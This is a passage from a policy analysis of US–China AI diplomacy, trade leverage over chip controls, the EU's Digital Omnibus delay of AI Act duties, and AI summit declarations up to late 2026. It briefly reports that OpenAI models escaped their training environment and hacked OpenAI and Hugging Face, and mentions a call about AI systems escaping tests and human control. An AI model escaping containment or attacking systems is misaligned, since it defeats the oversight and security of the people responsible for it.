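Defenders of the controls also value them as leverage. The clearest case began in September 2025, when BIS extended its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods. The new Affiliates Rule covered any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted organisations. Ten days after it took effect, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

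Trump and Xi met in South Korea a few weeks later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) does not mention a trade deal and says the bureau will continue to evaluate national security interests. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the suspension as an exchange. China suspended its October measures and agreed to issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

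Both sides again treated the two measures as a pair in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November and runs to 10 January. China announced the same day that it would extend its own waivers by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

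This shows that China will make some concessions to get American controls lifted. But much of what Washington gained was relief from a measure China introduced after the American rule was issued. The general licences were a more substantial gain because they eased restrictions dating from 2023.

The exchange also hurt safety diplomacy. Either Washington gave up some national security protection for a supply of metals, or it had been misleading to call the Affiliates Rule a security measure. The 25% tariff on the H200 also began as a way for the US government to take a share of the revenue, which Trump announced in December 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that other security measures are negotiable, and ask for better chips in return for a promise about dangerous models. An American negotiator could offer the same trade.

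There is no public sign that either government has traded chip access or a tariff truce for safety precautions. Such a deal would set a bad precedent, because each side would have a reason to withhold precautions that it ought to take anyway. For this reason, Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* for keeping chip access and tariff truces out of the safety talks.

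### The suspicion that safety means containment

Before the September 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, warned that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, who reported the warning, thinks Chinese officials share this fear because they have watched the US government justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds. The account does not speak for the Chinese government, but Xi said something similar in July, when he called for AI to remain under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

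Amodei's essay strengthened the suspicion. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China", and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. They had a point, since Amodei did want to slow China down, but he also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. He can sincerely hold both views, but a Chinese official has no easy way to tell whether an American who proposes limits cares more about the dangers of AI or about keeping the US ahead.

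Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks the US and Chinese governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which left the United States to set most of the terms. If Chinese officials worry that Washington will define safety to suit itself, an obvious remedy would be to propose their own definition.

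Americans have their own doubts. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, asked its fellows about the September summit and published their answers in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). James Lewis expected Xi to seek concessions while giving up little in return, and said that most of China's past commitments had produced no results. Kevin Allison argued that the two governments mean different things by risk, because Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum pointed to the two countries' mid-2010s agreement to stop hacking each other, which she considers more or less dead.

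Allison's objection has some merit, because China's early AI rules did concentrate on political content. But Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, suggesting that attention has shifted from what systems can say to what they can do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Company practice is less encouraging, with only five of ten leading Chinese developers publishing safety test results alongside any release over the past year. China's researchers appear to take the danger seriously, but Washington cannot tell from this whether Beijing would hold its companies to an agreement.

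Mistrust now extends to ordinary products. According to Xiao, a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. Either government may have had good technical reasons. But when security warnings also help domestic companies, the other side will tend to discount them, even when they are true.

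### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and China used its account to protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI. On the same day, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official Ryan Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". He says that neither side had done the diplomatic groundwork and that they arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

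No second meeting followed for more than two years. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The global tariffs, Chinese controls on rare earths, the Affiliates Rule and then the truce followed in 2025. The gap between meetings had already lasted eight months when Trump took office, so poor preparation and a change of government explain its beginning better than tariffs do, although the escalation of 2025 is unlikely to have helped end it.

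Unofficial contacts between Chinese and Western experts continued throughout the trade conflict. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part, says mutual interest sustains it in the absence of mutual trust. Thorbecke counts a dozen informal discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, though Xiao says direct contact between researchers has become harder.

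Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House's written account of the summit, lists new boards of trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and promises on rare earths, but does not mention AI. Bessent did say that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Since the White House's account included even beef and poultry, the omission of AI suggests that the agreement on it still had very little substance.

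Events over the summer gave both governments new reasons to distrust each other and to talk. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. AI models also escaped from tests in a series of incidents. In July, according to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xiao adds that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the intrusion at Hugging Face.

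The United States and China resumed talks in September, unusually as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the truce (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

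Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the first written commitments. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and commits to the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November. Neither passage defines an incident or requires either government to report one.

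The leaders' remarks differed more than the texts did. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. The same round of diplomacy produced the truce extension and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

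Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued the rule on overseas data centres. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

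This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is much less firm. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's wording does not specify what counts as a major operation, or whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

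Bessent described a "robust discussion" on trade but gave no specifics. The leaders left the proposed tariff cuts and the future of the truce for their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview does not mention the AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for November.

### Did trade diplomacy reopen the channel?

Trade diplomacy explains a good deal about how the talks resumed. The first session took place within a trade negotiation, and the leaders' summits, which both governments had strong commercial reasons to hold, set the deadlines. Hass pointed out in July that announcing an AI dialogue in May, with another summit due in September, created an expectation of progress by September. The treasury secretary announced the AI understandings of May and November. Without the trade conflict, senior officials would have had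 fewer occasions to meet.

But trade cannot explain why they chose to discuss AI. Hass thought the most pressing concern was that AI could worsen cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Edelman had heard Chinese participants worry about its use in bioterrorism. The escapes in July and August came too late to explain the May decision, but they probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel in September.

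Hostile trade measures do not always prevent a meeting. The Geneva talks went ahead on the day of a tariff increase. The chip rule of November 2026 was the kind of last-minute restriction that Xiao had warned against, yet Xi still met Trump that week. Restrictions may, however, reduce what the two sides are willing to put in writing. The September summit, which followed a truce extension, led to matching texts, while the November meeting led only to an oral claim by one side. Two summits are too few to establish a pattern, and Trump's dislike of AI regulation could by itself explain the limited result in Shenzhen.

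The governments seem to have resumed talks because of a shared fear, and trade diplomacy provided the time and place. The link to trade makes the dialogue easier to start but also easier to lose, because China's commerce ministry plans to handle follow-up work through the trade consultations. If those collapse, the AI dialogue will need new officials and a new place to meet. The incident channel would be easier to protect, since two technical agencies could run it without trade negotiators. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in each government, which would require little trust and no agreement about chips.

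## Tariff threats and the European Union's AI law

The US dispute with the European Union is more about how the EU regulates American companies, whereas its dispute with China is largely about what Chinese companies can buy. The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened the EU over its digital laws, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the most demanding parts of its AI law. European governments and companies had their own reasons to want the delay, so the threats that preceded it may not have caused it.

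### How the AI Act works

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It mostly regulates AI systems according to what people use them for, and it bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

Most of the Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, assessing students or helping the police. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must assess and reduce its risks, check the data used to develop it, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the law's requirements.

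For some other systems, the Act mainly requires transparency. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and AI-generated images, audio, video and text must carry a mark that software can detect. The Act sets almost no requirements for most remaining systems, such as spam filters.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and these rules apply whatever people use the models for. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Following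 a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers.

The Act addresses frontier AI most directly through these duties on the most powerful models. The high-risk rules are not designed for dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so delaying them mainly sets back AI ethics and ordinary product safety.

### Why EU law matters elsewhere

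The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Cooley points out. EU rules can also spread beyond that market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

EU rules spread abroad partly through companies. The EU has 450 million consumers, and a firm that must change its product to reach them may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. The law firm Steptoe says the market is so large that big technology companies have to align their practices worldwide with EU standards. Governments can also copy the rules, as Brazil did when it modelled much of its 2018 data protection law on the EU's.

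Companies probably have more reason to apply the AI Act's model rules worldwide than its high-risk rules. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries, so a safety test done to comply with the Act also benefits customers in Brazil or Japan. The high-risk rules cover products such as hiring software, whose sellers can more easily limit the extra documents and human oversight to European customers.

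This reach is also one reason Washington objects to European regulation. An American company can treat a rule that applies only in Europe as a cost of doing business there, but a rule that also changes the product it sells at home looks more like a foreign government making American policy.

### From Turnberry to the July 2026 investigation

Most of the American complaints concern two other EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest online platforms can use their power against competitors, for example by steering customers towards their own services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers transparency, illegal content and other risks on online platforms. In February 2025 Trump ordered USTR, the US trade office, to scrutinise both laws and European taxes on digital services.

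In July 2025 the United States and the EU reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland. The US would limit its tariffs on most European goods to 15%, and the EU would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The two sides did not agree on a written statement until 21 August, partly because they disagreed about what counted as a non-tariff barrier. American negotiators said the term included the EU's digital rules, according to TRT World's *EU resists US pressure on digital law in trade deal talks* (2025). Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) reports that the US particularly wanted to leave room for concessions on the Digital Services Act (DSA).

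The EU largely kept its digital laws out of its trade deal with the United States. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), both sides promise to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", but the text names no EU digital law. The EU's main specific promise on digital regulation is that it will not introduce network usage fees, which would make big online platforms pay telecoms operators for their traffic. The statement does name EU laws on deforestation, carbon charges at the border and corporate sustainability, and the EU promises to address American concerns about them.

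Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks". Brussels Signal (2025), which reported his remark, noted that the vague wording could still let American officials challenge the AI Act later.

In the deal, the EU kept its own digital rules but moved closer to the American position on AI chips. It said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States, to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

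The calm lasted about two weeks. On 4 September the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion for breaching antitrust rules. The next day Trump threatened to open a Section 301 case (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

The most explicit offer came on 24 November 2025, when US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and trade representative Jamieson Greer visited Brussels. The EU wanted Washington to lower its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium. Lutnick told Bloomberg that if the EU rolled back its technology rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (*Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). The laws in dispute were the DMA and the DSA, according to European Newsroom, and the demand did not include the AI Act.

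In December, the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies in a dispute over rules for American platforms. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP and Mistral AI, a leading European developer of AI models, among the possible targets.

In April 2026, Greer said Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (ITIF, 2026, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*). But on 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, and the next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).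 US lawmakers had asked him for an investigation a few days earlier, naming the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

| Date | American step | European rules at issue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Order to USTR to scrutinise EU rules | DMA, DSA and digital services taxes |
| July–August 2025 | Turnberry negotiations | Digital rules, especially the DSA; the final statement names none |
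| September 2025 | Threat of a Section 301 case | Fines on Google and Apple |
| November 2025 | Offer to ease steel and aluminium tariffs | DMA and DSA |
| December 2025 | Threat against European service companies | Digital rules and taxes in general |
| July 2026 | Announcement of a Section 301 investigation | Fines on US technology companies, most recently under the DMA |

ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the investigation, considers the DMA discriminatory. According to Euronews (2025), Šefčovič replies that the rules are the same for everyone who operates in the EU. Both have a point, since the DMA does not single out American firms by name, but most of the platforms large enough to fall under it are American.

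Weakening the DSA could affect AI, although none of these steps targeted the AI Act specifically. In January 2026 the Commission used the DSA to investigate the social network X over its Grok chatbot, which users had used to make sexualised images of real people. If Brussels gave up DSA powers in return for cheaper steel exports, it could lose one of its ways to act against harmful AI on large platforms.

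The Turnberry statement's vague promise about "unjustified" digital barriers has also become more important, because USTR's proposed tariffs over excess capacity would rise for European goods if the EU did not keep to its trade deal. Washington could argue that a digital law it dislikes is such a barrier and that the EU is breaking the deal by leaving the law in place.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick's offer, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. The Commission wanted the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to start only after companies had the technical standards they needed to comply. For stand-alone systems, the duties would start six months after the standards were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest.

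The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both preferred fixed dates. They did not want the Commission to decide when such important duties would start, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

The negotiations then stalled over a different question, whether to leave AI in products such as medical devices and toys to the laws that already cover those products. Many members of the Parliament wanted to do so, but the Council resisted, and the talks broke down early on 29 April after 12 hours. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had backed looser rules for industrial AI, and that the German manufacturer Siemens wanted an end to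 "double regulation". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators, warned that the change would split one law into "twelve separate compliance logics".

The two sides compromised on 7 May. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law. For the other products, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where the product's own law gives at least as much protection. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. After the Council's approval, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone high-risk duties would have started.

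| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for making sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
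| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products. Some of its effects will last longer, because a system already on the market when the duties start can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies more time to sell systems that may never have to comply.

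The Omnibus also weakened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a system that only assists users or improves performance will usually fall outside the high-risk rules if its failure could not endanger anyone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises companies to check whether this change takes any of their systems out of the high-risk category.

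Most of the AI law's substance survived, however. The Commission had proposed exempting companies from registering a system in a public database if they had judged for themselves that it was not high-risk. The final law keeps the requirement but simplifies the form. Parliament and the Council also insisted that companies may process sensitive personal data to detect bias only when strictly necessary.

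Two changes strengthened the Act. New bans cover "nudifier" apps that make sexual images of real people, and general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office's powers also expanded to cover many AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as originally planned.

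So the EU's rules for frontier AI are at least as strong as they were before the Omnibus. People who cite the package as proof that Europe has abandoned AI safety are mostly citing a delay in other rules.

### Were the standards really not ready?

The official explanation for the delay, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that late standards and slow preparations in the member states had made the law harder to comply with than expected. The Act's requirements are general. For example, a company must make its system accurate and robust. The standards are supposed to explain how to do so and how to prove it, but the European standards bodies had not finished them.

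There is good evidence for this explanation. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its second deadline, 2 February 2026, for publishing guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. If the high-risk duties had started on time, companies would have had to guess what some of them required, and in some countries it would have been unclear who would enforce them.

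But missing standards can explain only part of the package. They are a reason to delay the duties, and they have little to do with narrowing the definition of a safety component or taking machinery out of the Act. The fixed dates also weaken the link between the delay and the standards. Under the Commission's original plan, the duties would have started early if the standards had arrived early. Now companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

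The EU was also partly responsible for the problem it cited. The Commission might have put more effort into its own guidance if it had badly wanted the high-risk rules in force. Worries about the economy help explain why so many European politicians were content to wait.

### The Draghi report and European competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States in innovation, partly because of heavy regulation and differences between national rules. In November 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in the Budapest Declaration. The Commission then set out to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for smaller firms.

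The AI Act was only one target of the EU's campaign for simpler rules. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten omnibus packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's announcement of the final AI changes, traces them to the Draghi report and the Budapest Declaration. Both came before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his tariff threats cannot have started the campaign.

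The arguments during the negotiations also fit this explanation. The talks stopped in April over the burden on European manufacturers, who had the German chancellor's support. DigitalEurope, an industry association representing companies that would benefit from lighter rules, said a better law could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary costs. The figure deserves some scepticism because of that interest, but it shows what lawmakers were hearing.

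The Omnibus may not make Europe more competitive. MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, doubt that regulation is what holds European technology companies back. They point instead to Europe's divided market, shortage of investment capital and harsh bankruptcy laws. Draghi's report also covered many of these problems. The EU may have postponed the law first because that is much easier than integrating 27 countries' capital markets.

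### How much did American pressure matter?

MacCarthy and Propp conclude that fear for European innovation explains the Omnibus better than pressure from Trump does. Their best evidence is that the Omnibus did not touch the DMA or the DSA, the laws that most angered Washington. In the week it proposed the package, the Commission also began investigating whether to apply the DMA's strictest rules to the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. A few weeks later it fined X €120 million under the DSA. The Commission probably would not have taken these steps at that time if it were trying to appease Washington.

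The Commission denies that foreign governments have any influence over its digital laws. On the day of Lutnick's offer, Teresa Ribera, one of its vice-presidents, said the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Her statement accurately described how the EU treated the DMA and DSA that autumn. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because a government can ease a law without negotiating over it, in the hope of avoiding a threat.

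There are some signs of that hope. EU officials presented the Omnibus to their American counterparts on 24 November, according to *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The EU officials may have expected some credit for it. Easing the AI Act would also have been a convenient concession, since the Commission could make it without appearing to surrender on the laws Washington had named.

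American companies also had influence. According to the Fudan University article, industry representatives made up a large majority at five meetings where the Commission tested its ideas for the Omnibus, while few civil society groups took part. But lobbying by American companies is different from a tariff threat by their government. Companies lobbied against the AI Act before the trade conflict of 2025 and would presumably continue if Washington dropped every tariff.

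The case for blaming trade conflict is therefore fairly weak. The threats came before the delay, but they concerned other laws. The officials who proposed the delay gave different reasons, and European industry was already winning the argument for simpler rules. Late standards made some postponement hard to avoid, and concern about competitiveness helps explain why the EU went further than the standards required. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but the delay would probably have happened without it.

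### Do concessions invite further demands?

ECFR's commentary makes a different criticism of the Omnibus: even if Washington did not cause the changes, easing the rules taught it that pressure works. The Commission had accepted the American claim that Europe regulates too much, and Lutnick responded by telling European officials that the changes did not go far enough, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

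Something similar happened with the EU's supply-chain laws, on which it had made promises at Turnberry. The EU narrowed these laws under pressure from businesses, but Washington said this was not enough either, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

These cases show that concessions did not satisfy the Trump administration, but it is harder to show that the concessions caused the later demands. Washington had been complaining about the DMA and DSA long before the Omnibus, and the threats of September 2025 and July 2026 both followed large fines. The EU has come under pressure both when it eased its rules and when it enforced them. Easing the AI Act gave the DMA no visible protection. Trump announced his investigation on 24 July 2026, which happened to be the day the EU published the Omnibus in its official journal.

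The critics advise the EU to enforce existing laws more firmly and be ready to retaliate. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it has never used, lets it restrict trade with a country that uses economic threats to change EU policy. Steptoe suggests that the EU could, for example, withhold the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. Such a threat might deter Washington, but it would also put the supply of AI chips at the centre of a second trade conflict, and Europe depends heavily on American chips and cloud services.

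### The EU's weight in international negotiations

The EU has no frontier AI company to match the American leaders, so its influence over AI safety depends heavily on its market and its laws. The Omnibus leaves the market as attractive as before. The main drawback of the Omnibus is that the EU will have little experience with the high-risk rules to show other governments until 2028. Countries deciding whether to copy the rules cannot yet see how much they cost or whether they prevent harm, so they may prefer to wait.

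The EU has also made its promises look less reliable. It began revising the AI Act less than two years after the law came into force, and moved the most important deadline a few days before that deadline arrived. Commenting on the proposed revision, Bradford said Europe was "moving away from the high water mark of regulation". CEPA describes a "Washington Pull" that draws Europe towards the more permissive American approach. Negotiators from other countries could reasonably wonder whether the EU will keep to the new dates.

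This matters less for frontier AI, because the duties on the most powerful models are in effect and the Commission can now enforce them. When European officials discuss model testing or incident reporting with other governments, they can point to binding rules that already cover American developers. Trade conflict has not ended that discussion with Washington. Steptoe noted in spring 2026 that, after Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, the Trump administration was again exploring ways to coordinate on AI safety, including vetting new models.

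A more serious test will come if the Commission fines an American company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so one of the largest companies could face a fine of billions of euros. Trump responded to the big fines on Google with trade threats within a day, and he would probably respond to a fine under the AI Act in the same way. The Commission might then hesitate to enforce its frontier AI rules, even without having agreed to weaken them.

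## What summit declarations promised, and who signed them

Summit declarations are not binding, so a government risks far less by signing one than by enforcing a law such as the AI Act. But they show which governments were willing to take part and which dangers they would name together. The early declarations warned of catastrophe, while those of 2025 were mostly about economic opportunity. In autumn 2026, the dangers of frontier AI appeared again in texts that neither the United States nor China signed.

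| Text | Signatories | US | China | EU | Main risk named | Most concrete commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Joint research and further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Signed both | Signed neither | Signed both | Help with chemical or biological weapons; loss of human oversight | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |
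| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | Signed | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use | A platform for public-interest AI |
| G7 in Canada, June 2025 | G7 leaders | Joined | Not a member | Took part | Strain on power grids; exclusion from the technology | A plan to help smaller firms adopt AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unequal access; security in general terms | Voluntary sharing of AI tools |
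| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | G7 leaders | Joined | Not a member | Took part | Harm to children | Coordinated action on AI-generated child abuse material |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Did not sign | Did not sign | Commission president signed | AI systems escaping tests and human control | None; it asks for mandatory testing and a possible new institution |
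| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six to nine countries, about ten companies | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not listed | Dangerous misuse and loss of control | Shutdown mechanisms; publication of test findings |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these texts in which the United States and China both acknowledged a risk of catastrophe. The signatories warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised little beyond studying the risks together and meeting again. China signed about two weeks after the United States tightened its chip export controls, so those controls alone did not keep China from taking part.

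The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific results, but from a narrower group of participants. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, meaning the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without safeguards. One example was the ability to substantially help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

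China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The United States had raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips a week earlier. The timing at most suggests a link, because China had signed at Bletchley soon after a more direct blow to its AI industry.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety plan before the French summit and to set its own risk thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Nobody could punish a company for breaking these promises, and a company could set lenient thresholds.

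### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, dealt mainly with access to the technology, jobs, energy use and the market power of large companies. It mentioned safety only briefly and contained none of the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had agreed to work on. China, India and the EU signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

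Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to American thinking. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse a very promising technology. He also objected to "ideological bias" in AI. Some Republicans believe that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and they are right to the extent that the term sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change. They were unlikely to support a statement with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title.

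The American case included trade complaints about foreign regulation. Vance criticised the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, under which American companies face large fines. But his main objection was to regulating AI at all, and it would have applied just as much if Europe and America had been on good trading terms.

Britain gave very different reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Trade was not among the reasons it gave. Some critics suspected that the government wanted to stay close to the United States, which it denied. Trump had ordered 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium the day before, so Britain had a motive to avoid annoying him.

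Britain's official explanation for not signing is still plausible. Within days, Britain renamed its testing institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which fits a government that cared more about security than about the social questions in the Paris text. But the new name would also have pleased Washington, so it doesn't show why Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement did too little about one of the main dangers, so it is misleading to treat the two refusals as a joint rejection of safety.

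### Prosperity at the G7, access in New Delhi

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which included testing for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. At their 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which Kraus found does not contain the word "safety".

The count is a fair guide to the contents here, though counting words is a crude test because governments can address a danger without using that word. The leaders did not mention AI-assisted biological weapons or fraud with faked video. They worried about strain on power grids and about people and businesses missing out on the technology, and they attached a plan to help small and medium-sized companies adopt it.

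The New Delhi summit of February 2026 had a similar emphasis, but with developing countries in mind. According to *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, official delegations came from more than 80 countries and their declaration had seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which was to democratise access to AI resources.

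That criticism seems fair. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, as they had at Bletchley, but this one offered only voluntary schemes. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration did not require it to do anything. Attendance alone would therefore overstate how much international cooperation the summit achieved.

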